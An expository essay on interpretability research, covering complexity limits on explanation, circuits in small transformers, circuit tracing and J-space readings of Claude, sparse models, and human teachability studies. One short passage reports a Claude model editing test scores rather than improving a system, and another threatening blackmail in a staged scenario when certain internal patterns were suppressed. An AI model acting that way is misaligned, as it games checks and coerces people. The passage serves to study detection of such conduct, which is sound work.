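Even if a good explanation exists, finding it may take too long. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies questions about models that turn a set of yes/no answers into one yes/no verdict. One question is about sufficient reasons, which are sets of answers that guarantee a verdict whatever the other answers are. For example, if a model always gives the same verdict when answers 2 and 5 on a form are both yes, those two answers are a sufficient reason for that verdict.

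| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few answers would have to change to flip the verdict? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| How small is the smallest sufficient reason? | fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some answers fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give a yes? | #P-complete | fast | #P-complete |

A method is fast if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Nobody knows a method for NP-complete problems that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. They believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, and #P-complete problems, which involve counting solutions, are even harder.

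Neural networks are the hardest to explain, or tied for hardest, on every question. Whether linear models or trees are easier to explain depends on the question. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right measure of interpretability, and model B is a reason for caution. People can easily understand its rule, but every sufficient reason for its verdicts contains all eight answers, because changing any one of them flips the verdict.

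Finding an explanation can be harder when it only has to make a model's verdict likely instead of certain. For a decision tree, a program can quickly find a set of input values that guarantees the verdict but would no longer do so if any one value were removed. If the set only has to make the verdict likely, finding such a minimal set is NP-hard (no known algorithm does it quickly in every case), according to earlier results summarized in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026).

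Interpretability researchers often look for circuits, which are small parts of a network that do a particular job. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed this search in multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of network that also forms part of language models. They define a circuit as a set of neurons, and call it sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when all the other neurons are off. Finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete for one input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the circuit has to work for every input. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest.

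Adolfi and colleagues also identified an easier but still useful task, which is to find a circuit that works on one input and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. A program can do this quickly, for example by switching off neurons one at a time until the output changes, then switching the last one back on. The circuit may contain many neurons that contribute nothing, and it may fail on other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that current search methods are good at finding circuits of this type, which would explain why some circuits look right in tests but fail elsewhere.

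All these hardness results are about the worst case and rest on widely believed but unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP. They rule out a method that is fast for every possible network, but training may produce networks that are easier than the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the evidence so far points against it. The results also have little bearing on how hard an explanation is to understand once someone has found it. Similarly, anyone can check a finished sudoku grid, even for puzzles so large that solving them can take an impractically long time.

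### Separating facts from the machinery that uses them

Lillicrap and Kording suggest dividing an account of the brain into compact principles and data that don't compress. They count learning rules as principles and what the brain has learned as data. But what a trained network has learned could include both. A language model has to store each country's capital separately, because no rule leads from France to Paris. It may still use the same method to look up every capital, and a person could understand that method without knowing any of the capitals.

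On this reply, the network does store countless facts that don't compress, but premise 1 is false because understanding the network doesn't require a compact description of the whole. The conclusion then weakens to the claim that the network can't be wholly understood. The reply is more convincing for balloons than for Go, where the long tail of small rules seems to be the machinery itself. It also assumes that networks keep facts and machinery reasonably separate, which training doesn't force them to do.

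A description can also leave out facts that the reader already knows. "This neuron responds to cats" is short only because the reader knows what cats look like. If h is everything a person knows, the relevant length is closer to K(f|h) than to K(f), where K(f|h) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the model f when given h as input. K(f|h) is never much longer than K(f) and can be far shorter. So even if premise 3 is true, a person may be able to use a short description and supply many of the facts herself. No one knows everything in a large language model's training data, but people can look up much of what they don't know.

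Other replies deny the step from 4 to 5. Even if no compact description could perform the network's tasks, a person may not need one that does. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, quotes Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that people can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". A researcher who wants to steer a model roughly can use a cruder description than one who has to guarantee that it is safe. This reply again leaves the network "not wholly" understandable. It also doesn't answer Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry about exceptions, which is most serious for the researcher who needs the guarantee.

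### Explanations already inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and question premise 3. They equate structure with compressibility, and argue that the world has structure, that training data inherit it, and that a network that generalises to new cases must have learned some of it. They conclude that such a network contains an implicit explanation of its outputs, consisting of the steps it goes through and the input features it represents along the way. Researchers can then aim to recover those steps, which is a stricter goal than finding any simple rule with similar outputs.

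The argument gives a good reason to expect some structure in a successful network, but it doesn't show that the structure is small or that people could grasp it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks may rely on memorised answers or a jumble of faulty shortcuts. A network might also depend on what they call alien concepts, which are important to its computation but which nobody can translate into terms people understand.

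Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything that matters to the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class". In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Both forms allow people plenty of time, good explanations, memory aids and other tools, so the principle could be true even if no unaided person could understand such an intelligence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present it as a conjecture and don't argue that it is true, but they think interpretability research depends on at least the weak form.

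The principle is hard to assess because its proponents don't say which systems belong to the class. If the class contained only systems that people can understand, the principle would be true by definition. They hope for something like Alan Turing's result that one general-purpose computer can simulate any other, but for explanation instead of simulation. But simulation is too easy to support the comparison, since a person with enough paper can simulate any network without understanding it.

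A concept that nobody has today is not necessarily alien. Before the seventeenth century, nobody had a general concept of a derivative, a quantity's rate of change at a given instant, but teenagers now learn it at school.

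## How much of large models has been explained

So far, researchers have had the most success explaining tiny networks that each do one piece of arithmetic. They have explained parts of some behaviours in large language models, but nobody has explained a whole large language model.

### A network that adds by going round a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, that had learned modular addition. This is the arithmetic of clocks, where 9 + 5 gives 2 on a 12-hour clock. The network's clock had 113 hours, so it took two numbers from 0 to 112 and had to output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. It had one layer, 512 neurons and about 227,000 parameters, and was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

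Nobody told the network how to add. It arrived at this method:

1. It places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores the angle as a sine and a cosine. It does this for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It adds the two angles, using identities that students learn in trigonometry:
 cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
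 sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For each possible answer c, it turns back by the angle wc, which gives cos(w(a+b−c)). This equals 1, the highest value a cosine can have, when c is the right answer.
4. It adds up the cosines for the five frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

The circle accounts for the remainder because adding 113 to a number brings it back to the same place. The network needs several frequencies because, with only one, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. For example, 100 + 30 should give 17. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for 17, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, 17 gets a total of 5 and 25 gets about 1.4.

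Nanda and colleagues tested this account. A formula built from the five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores for the possible answers. Removing any one of the five frequencies from those scores greatly increased the network's error, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70 per cent.

The account also explains why this network groks. In the first 1,400 passes through the data, it memorised answers. Over the next 8,000, it built the circle method, but the memorised answers still spoiled its performance on new pairs. A penalty on large weights then removed the memorised answers, and performance on new pairs jumped. Without this penalty or something similar, the networks didn't grok.

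This is probably the best-known network that people have worked out, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues didn't explain how the neurons carry out step 2. Each neuron only adds up weighted inputs and replaces negative totals with zero, so it isn't obvious how a layer of them could multiply sines by cosines. The explanation also may not apply to other networks. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers found that changing the training settings led networks to learn different circuits for the same task.

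Modular multiplication looked much harder to explain than addition. When researchers analysed it with the tools that had worked for addition, the network seemed to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the choice of tool. If the clock has a prime number of hours, every number on it except 0 is a power of one suitable number. On a seven-hour clock, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying is therefore a matter of adding exponents. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, they found that the network used only a few frequencies, much as in addition. Like model B, it had a long description in one language and a short one in another. Other networks that look too complicated to explain may also have short descriptions in the right language, but nobody can assume that they do.

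### Using an explanation to prove something

An explanation can pass a researcher's tests and still leave out something important. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed the stricter test of using the explanation to prove mathematically that the model reaches a certain accuracy.

Researchers trained 151 transformers, each with 8,320 parameters, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. They all worked in roughly the same way, by paying more attention to larger numbers (about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1) and copying the number that got the most attention.

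Someone who knew nothing about how the model works could still prove its accuracy by running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. An explanation lets them skip most of that work, but the proof must then use the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. If the explanation leaves out a lot, the guaranteed accuracy will be low.

| Proof | What it uses | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
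|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | nothing about the model's insides | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Medium | how the model divides into separate paths | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Short | also how attention depends on a number's size | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

A better explanation made a shorter proof possible, but shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. The strength of the guarantee also depended on how accurate the explanation was. Among short proofs that used the same simplified description of attention, the guarantee was usually stronger for models that matched the description more closely.

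The gap between 70.2 and 99.92 per cent comes from many small errors in the explanation, not from frequent failures by the models. These errors mostly cancel out in practice, but the proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all add up. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of the attention calculation separately, the possible errors compounded until the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, and suggest that researchers may have to accept guarantees about typical cases.

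*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to grade any causal explanation of a network for accuracy and simplicity. That seems right in principle, but these transformers had a single layer and none of the neurons that caused trouble in the addition network. A large language model has many layers, and small errors could build up across them.

### Tracing circuits in a commercial language model

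Neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so a map of the neurons is hard to read. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) instead use features, like those of a sparse autoencoder. They train a replacement for the model's layers of neurons, made of these features, to give the same outputs as the original layers. For one prompt at a time, they draw a graph of which features affect which others, remove the less important ones and group similar ones by hand. Since the graph describes the replacement, they test it by suppressing or boosting some features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as expected from the graph.

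*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose size Anthropic has not published. On a prompt for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model's answer changed to "Sacramento". The graph also showed a path from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas.

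Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths. One estimates the rough size of the answer, and the other uses a kind of lookup table in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues checked every feature's behaviour on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and found that they had mislabelled a number of features when they relied on examples of text alone. Labels for features that nobody can check this thoroughly are probably no more reliable than those first labels.

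Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and they say that even these cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues list several things that the graphs miss:

- **Attention.** The graphs show what information the model moves from one word to another, but not why it moves it. Asked a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Haiku picked option B, 1945. The graph traced this to a feature for text that comes after "(B)", which doesn't explain how the model knew that 1945 was correct.
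- **Errors in the replacement.** With 30 million features, the replacement still had a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent on Haiku. For one request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly everything in the relevant part of the graph was error.
- **Inactive features.** Sometimes the model gives an answer because something has switched off its "can't answer" features. A graph of active features doesn't show this.

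They also measured how well the replacement matched a smaller, 18-layer research model. On prompts where the original model was right but not very confident, the replacement chose the same next word about half the time. When the researchers changed a feature in both models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. This resembles the problem of compounding errors in the proofs.

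### Training networks that are easier to explain

Another approach is to train a network that is simpler inside from the start. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

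The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted text equally well. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and its circuit had 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type. The model could still do the task when the researchers froze every other node at its average value, but it did badly when they disabled only the circuit.

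Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. When they tested this, the model made the mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers had worked out roughly what would follow from their explanation before they ran the test, as de Regt and Dieks's criterion requires.

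*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse transformers one at a time, far more than in dense models. However, the same weight can have different roles in different circuits.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits simple. They picked three simple-looking circuits to interpret by hand, and each took about a day. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. They have begun to train sparse models alongside dense ones, with "bridges" that translate between the two, so that a readable circuit in the sparse model might explain the dense one. In two early tests, changing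 a feature in the sparse model and carrying the change across the bridge shifted the dense model's output in the expected direction.

### The readable part of Claude

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers reported a way to read some of what a much larger model is computing. Their technique, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes in full, looks for internal activity that makes the model more likely to use a particular word later on. Let h_ℓ be the model's activations at layer ℓ and h_final its activations at the last layer. The researchers calculate how a small change in h_ℓ would change h_final, and average this over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

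J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and converting the result into word scores in the usual way gives a ranked list of words. The researchers call the patterns behind these words the J-space.

The words often name an intermediate step. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the J-space although neither the question nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6, so the pattern affects the answer.

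According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the J-space makes up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. When the researchers removed it, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it almost lost the ability to reason in several steps. In another test, they gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped the J-space pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the passage was in French, but when asked to continue it, Claude wrote good Spanish.

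The J-space therefore lets people see some of the model's reasoning but little of how it writes grammatical Spanish. In roughly the first third of the layers, the word lists are mostly unreadable. The method also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and a word on the list doesn't show how the model arrived at it.

A small share of the activity could matter a great deal to some behaviours and not at all to others, so the figure for Claude doesn't show that people understand a tenth of the model. The other figures have similar problems. A replacement can produce the right next word through a different computation from the original's, and a feature can reconstruct activations well without meaning anything to a person. Bushnaq and colleagues came closer to measuring lost ability by comparing their short description of a small language model with an earlier checkpoint of the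 same model. But even a perfect score there wouldn't show that anyone understood the components. Nobody has yet measured what share of a large model's behaviour people can explain, and researchers would first have to agree on how to count it.

### Full explanation or enough for the job

Researchers also disagree about how much explanation to aim for. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued that people need something like an MRI scanner for AI before AI systems become extremely powerful. It would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model. He expected a reliable scanner within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of being able to detect most problems in models by 2027. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts.

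In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) argue for explaining trained systems as a whole, because explanations of single outputs don't tell people how a system will behave in new situations, which they need to know to keep it safe. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary testing hadn't led anyone to expect this, but researchers could explain it once they found neurons in CLIP that respond to both the picture of a thing and its written name. The example is a good argument for looking inside a model but a weaker one for explaining the whole system, because the researchers needed to understand only one part of CLIP to explain the mistake.

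In late 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, led by Neel Nanda of the modular addition work, shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to seeking partial explanations, which they choose for a particular task and judge by whether they help with it. Gao and colleagues take a middle position. They would like to build fully interpretable models as capable as GPT-3, but for the most advanced models they suggest "seeking to understand less", for example by explaining only how a model behaves when it deceives or refuses.

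The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Amodei's goal for 2027 is to detect problems, which might not require a full explanation, just as an MRI scan can reveal a tumour without explaining how the body works. Tools that explain only part of a model have already found some problems. When Claude Opus 4.6 edited a file of test scores instead of improving the system as it was supposed to, "manipulation" appeared in its J-space. In a staged scenario that gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a chance to blackmail someone, its J-space contained "fake" and "fictional". The model behaved well, but it sometimes threatened blackmail when researchers suppressed these patterns.

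A partial tool can't show that nothing is wrong. Even if no worrying word appears in the J-space, a problem may still lie in the nine-tenths of the activity that the tool doesn't cover, or in a concept that no single word expresses.

### When an AI writes the explanation

Reading millions of features is too much work for people, so researchers have AI systems do some of it. Anthropic was already using AI to label features when Amodei wrote his essay. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences.

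Their method uses two copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and produces a guess ĥ at the activation. Training rewards the pair for a small error ‖h − ĥ‖². At first, the descriptions are summaries of the text the model was processing, and the guesses capture 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations. After training, the guesses capture 60 to 80 per cent.

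Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* contrasts this with earlier tools, whose outputs only trained researchers could interpret. Anyone can read the new descriptions, but they can be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a description could get the theme right but invent details, such as naming a king whom the text never mentioned. The reward requires only that the second copy can use the description, not that it be true. A LessWrong post, *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, reports that most of the names in one open-weight model's descriptions were false. Its author then added a reward for correct names, which made the descriptions more truthful without losing the information needed for reconstruction. This is a single informal experiment, but it suggests that a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that the details are true.

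The descriptions have some connection with what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a carrot, the description mentioned "rabbit" before the model had started the last line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and edited the other details to match. They then had the second copy turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time.

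Someone who reads these descriptions is like a patient reading a radiologist's report. The patient may learn something true and important about the scan without being able to interpret it herself. Similarly, a description of an activation tells the reader what the model is representing at one moment, but she may have no idea how the model will respond to a different prompt. She also can't tell from the wording alone which details are invented, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims repeated over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

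A report can still lead to understanding if people follow it up. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from slight evidence that the user's first language was Russian. This led researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language. They could check this cause themselves, and anyone who knows it can see why the problem affected several languages and how to fix it.

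People can't check every explanation an AI system produces. If a system labelled 30 million features, a person reading one label every ten seconds, day and night, would need nine and a half years to read them all. In practice, another AI system would probably choose which labels she saw, so she would rely on AI both to explain the features and to choose which explanations to check.

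## Teachability: measuring what a learner can do afterwards

A person can find an explanation of a model convincing and still be no better at any task. To find out whether the explanation taught her something, researchers can give her new problems and compare her score with that of someone who never saw it. They can do this regardless of who wrote the explanation, and without knowing exactly what she is thinking.

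### Michie's three grades of machine learning

In 1988, the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed grading machine-learning systems partly by whether people can learn from them. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, describe his three grades:

- **Weak.** The system makes better predictions as it gets more data.
- **Strong.** It also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as a set of logical rules.
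- **Ultra-strong.** It also teaches people what it has learned, and they then do better at the task than people who studied only the training data.

Most modern systems, including ordinary neural networks, meet only the first criterion. To test for the third, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, define the explanatory effect:

E_ex = (mean score of people taught with the machine's explanation) − (mean score of people who studied examples alone)

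The scores measure performance on new cases. An explanation is beneficial if E_ex is above zero and harmful if it is below zero. The second term matters because people improve with practice even without explanations. If both groups start at 50 per cent, and the group with explanations reaches 75 while the other reaches 70, the explanation accounts for only five points of the improvement.

A good explanation can have zero effect if the learner has no room to improve, like an adult who never loses at noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). An explanation can also have a positive effect without being true of the model. A good beginners' book on Go would improve a novice's play even if it were falsely presented as an account of how a Go network chooses its moves. False explanations are less of a problem when the system's output is a set of rules and the explanation just restates them, as in most of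 the trials below. With a neural network, researchers would also have to check that the explanation matches what the network does.

### How many examples a teacher needs

The people in the comparison group have only examples, so the explanatory effect depends on how much examples can teach. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, study this for an ideal teacher and learner. The learner starts with a class of possible rules and discards every rule that disagrees with an example. The teacher knows the right rule and picks examples until it is the only one left. The teaching dimension of a class C is the number of examples that the hardest rule in it requires:

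TD(C) = max over rules c in C of (fewest examples that leave only c)

The examples have to work for every learner who reasons this way. This requirement prevents the teacher and learner from agreeing on a code in which, say, showing form 17 first means "it's rule 17".

The same count can be worked out for a single rule. For three of the models of the eight-question form, it comes to:

| Model | Rules the learner considers | Number of rules | Examples needed |
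|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes if all the marked answers are yes | 256 | 3 |
| B | yes if an odd number of the marked answers are yes | 256 | 8 |
| C | any table of verdicts | 2²⁵⁶ | 256 |

For model A, the teacher first shows a form on which only answers 2 and 5 are yes. The verdict is yes, which rules out every rule that needs any other answer to be yes. A form on which only answer 5 is yes gets a no, so answer 2 is needed. A form on which only answer 2 is yes also gets a no, so answer 5 is needed too. In general, a rule of this kind that depends on r of the n answers takes r + 1 examples to teach, or n if that is fewer.

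For model B, the teacher can show eight forms, each with a single yes answer. The model's verdict on each form is yes, so every answer counts. Fewer examples are never enough, because each new form rules out either exactly half of the remaining rules or none, and getting from 256 rules to one takes eight halvings. For model C, the teacher has to show every form, since any form she left out could have either verdict.

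These numbers depend on what the learner already believes. If she also considers rules that require some answers to be no, model A takes four examples. If she thinks any table is possible, it takes 256, the same as model C. A person who saw model B's eight forms would probably not think of odd numbers, because the forms also fit "yes if any answer is yes", which most people would think of first. This may be part of why Feldman's participants found rules like model B so hard to learn from examples.

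Even a very short rule can take many examples to teach. Goldman and Kearns describe a class in which one rule always gives yes, and each of the others gives yes on every form but one. To teach "always yes" for the eight-question form, the teacher has to show all 256 forms, because until then the exception could be on a form the learner hasn't seen. Servedio (2001), in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, proved that even among fairly short, ordinary-looking formulas built only from "and" and "or", the number of examples needed to teach the hardest one grows exponentially with the number of questions. In such cases, one sentence of explanation can replace a very large number of examples.

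The teaching dimension also doesn't measure how much computation the learner needs. The small language used earlier to measure description length can express 2⁵³ rules of model D's kind. If these rules behave like random tables, 50 or so examples might be enough to identify model D. But the learner would have to check about nine quadrillion rules against those examples, running many of them for hundreds of rounds.

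### The cognitive window

Human learners can't search through that many rules, and they have trouble carrying out long calculations. Ai, Muggleton and their co-authors combine these two limits in what they call the cognitive window.

The first limit is on learning the rule. They assume that people search for rules by filling in templates with concepts they already know. If there are m templates with at most j conditions each, and p known concepts, the number of possible rules with n clauses is

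mⁿ × p^((1+j)n)

Ai and colleagues predict that the explanation will do harm when this number is larger than a group of people can search, because people will learn only part of the rule and make mistakes when they apply it. The limit differs between groups, and would presumably be higher for chess grandmasters than for beginners.

The second limit is on using the rule. They predict no benefit if applying the explanation takes as much mental effort as solving the problem without it. To estimate the effort, they count the symbols in every expression that a person has to deal with while applying the rule. A noughts-and-crosses board takes 10 symbols (nine squares and a name for the board), and working out a single legal move takes 34.

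The first limit is about compression, because a limit on the search is also a limit on the length of the description. The main trial had four templates with two conditions each and two known concepts, so the formula gives 32ⁿ possible rules, and picking out one takes 5n bits. The second limit is about simulation, because it applies to the steps and memory needed to run the rule. Model C's table would exceed the first limit. Model D's rule would exceed the second for anyone who already had the table of verdicts, because running the rule takes 8,000 steps and looking up a verdict takes eight.

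According to *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022), Michie similarly described a "human window" of programs that balance storage and computation well enough for people to understand them. A lookup table is nearly all storage, and model D is nearly all computation.

### Family trees and invented chemistry

Muggleton and colleagues tested people on the kind of rules produced by inductive logic programming, a method that learns logical rules from examples and background facts. In their first experiment, 78 cognitive science students in Osnabrück read rules for family relationships such as grandparent and ancestor. The relationships had meaningless names like "p", and the students answered seven questions about each.

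Some versions defined "parent" once and reused it, which cut the definition of great-grandparent from eight rules to three. The shorter version led to higher scores under only one combination of conditions, and that result could easily have been luck (p = 0.09). Scores varied more with whether students recognised the relationship. Students who worked out that a rule meant "ancestor" got 5.75 of the seven questions right on average, compared with 3.08 for those who named it wrongly. Thinking of the right name may have helped them answer, or the better students may have done well at both naming and answering.

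The second experiment tested Michie's third grade. The researchers disguised the grandparent relationship as a problem in made-up chemistry, so that nobody could rely on what they knew about families. A program called Metagol learned the rule from examples. People couldn't find the rule by studying the examples on their own, but they could apply it correctly once they had Metagol's version. Muggleton and colleagues conclude that some relationships are hard for people to discover but easy to understand when explained. Model B is probably another case. The result is encouraging, but everyone in the experiment already had the concept of a grandparent, and teaching a rule that is hard to spot is easier than teaching a concept that nobody has.

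### The Island Game

Ai, Muggleton and their co-authors tested whether a machine could teach people to play a game. They began with noughts and crosses, in separate trials with London undergraduates, German middle-school pupils and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The machine's explanations had no consistent effect. The researchers suspected that the adults already played too well to improve and that the pupils got more information than they could take in.

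They then disguised noughts and crosses by changing its layout. The resulting Island Game has nine territories on three islands, and each territory is marked with one or more resources. A player wins by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource. These winning combinations correspond to the lines in noughts and crosses.

Each person first chose moves in 15 positions, five that they could win in one move, five in two and five in three. Everyone then saw nine training positions and was shown which of two moves was right in each. One group also saw text and pictures explaining why, based on rules that a program called MIPlain had learned. Finally, everyone chose moves in rotated and flipped versions of the first 15 positions.

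MIPlain's rules use pairs, where a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty. To win in two moves, a player makes a move that leaves them with two pairs and their opponent with none, since the opponent can block only one pair. To win in three, the player makes one pair, which the opponent has to block, in a way that lets the player reach the position with two pairs on the next move. Written out in full, the rule for three moves has seven clauses.

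Ninety people from Mechanical Turk took part. The main analysis covers the 58 whose first scores were close to the average, with 29 in each group. The explanations made no clear difference to one-move wins, but people who saw them did better on two-move wins (p = 0.028) and worse on three-move wins (p = 0.005).

This pattern fits the cognitive window. Anyone can find a one-move win by looking, so a rule saves no effort. The rule for two moves is short, and it lets people count pairs instead of thinking through the opponent's replies. The rule for three moves seems to have been too long, and nobody gave a good description of how to win in three moves. When participants described their strategies in writing, those from Mechanical Turk seemed able to handle about two clauses, and a small group of students in Bamberg about four. The formula gives about 1,000 possible rules for two clauses, about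 a million for four and 34 billion for seven.

Learning part of a rule can be useless or even harmful. Half of model A's rule, "yes if answer 2 is yes", is right on 75 per cent of forms, the same as always answering no. A player who remembers only that she should make a pair might give up a habit that worked better.

The evidence for the window is weaker than the pattern makes it seem. The researchers estimated the limits of two and four clauses from the same trial that the limits were supposed to explain. They also compared three kinds of position, after three earlier trials had found nothing. After the usual correction for three comparisons, only the harm is still statistically significant. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that explanations can make people worse at a task than that they can make people better.

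### Learning to merge before learning to sort

The order in which people learn things may matter more than whether they get explanations. In the 2022 trial, people sorted pictures of fruit by weight, using an on-screen balance that compared two at a time. They learned to merge two rows that were already in order and to sort a jumbled row. An efficient method called merge sort combines the two tasks by merging short sorted rows into longer ones until everything is in order.

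Half of the participants learned merging before sorting, and the rest learned them in the opposite order. Within each half, some saw explanations of merging based on rules that a version of Metagol had learned. The researchers recruited 124 people and analysed the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to the average, about 20 in each of the four groups. They scored the final sorting test by how closely each person's order matched the correct one.

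People who had learned merging first were better at sorting (p = 0.001). Ai and colleagues suggest that knowing how to merge leaves less to learn about sorting, much as a defined term shortens a description. Metagol needed three rules for sorting once it had learned merging, compared with five otherwise. But people who learned merging first had also practised sorting more recently when they took the test, so fresher memories could explain some of the difference.

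The explanations had no significant effect on scores for merging or sorting. The researchers had predicted this for merging, because Metagol's rules offered no shortcut over what people would do anyway. The result agrees with the prediction, but a study with groups of 20 would often fail to detect a real benefit.

Some people also seem to have worked out good sorting methods like merge sort and quicksort, neither of which they had been taught. The researchers compared each person's sequence of weighings with those of 24 sorting programs. In the group that learned merging first without explanations, the number who used something like merge sort rose from two in training to nine in the test. In the group that learned merging first with explanations, the number who used something like quicksort rose from seven to 13. Quicksort picks one item, divides the rest into lighter and heavier, and sorts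 each part the same way. The researchers looked at several methods in each group and reported the clearest changes, so these numbers probably exaggerate the effect.

### Explanations that language models preferred

In the game and sorting trials, experts had to design templates that turned the machine's rules into readable explanations. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) used language models for most of this work. A logic-learning program first learned the rules. Two language models trained on computer code then described the rules in English, and another combined their descriptions into one explanation. Three language models scored the resulting explanations for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail. Experts made the final choice from the top-scoring quarter, and for one task they had to reject high-scoring explanations that ignored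 the structure of the problem.

The aim was to teach people how to find a fault quickly. An electrical circuit has one faulty gate, and each test narrows down where it could be. The best first test divides the possible faults as evenly as possible. If p is the fraction on the smaller side, the information gained is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four gives one bit of information, and one that splits them one and seven gives 0.54 bits. People scored points according to how much information their chosen test would give. After training on circuits, they answered five questions about circuits, five about blocked water pipes and five about finding a number in an ordered list, where the same strategy works.

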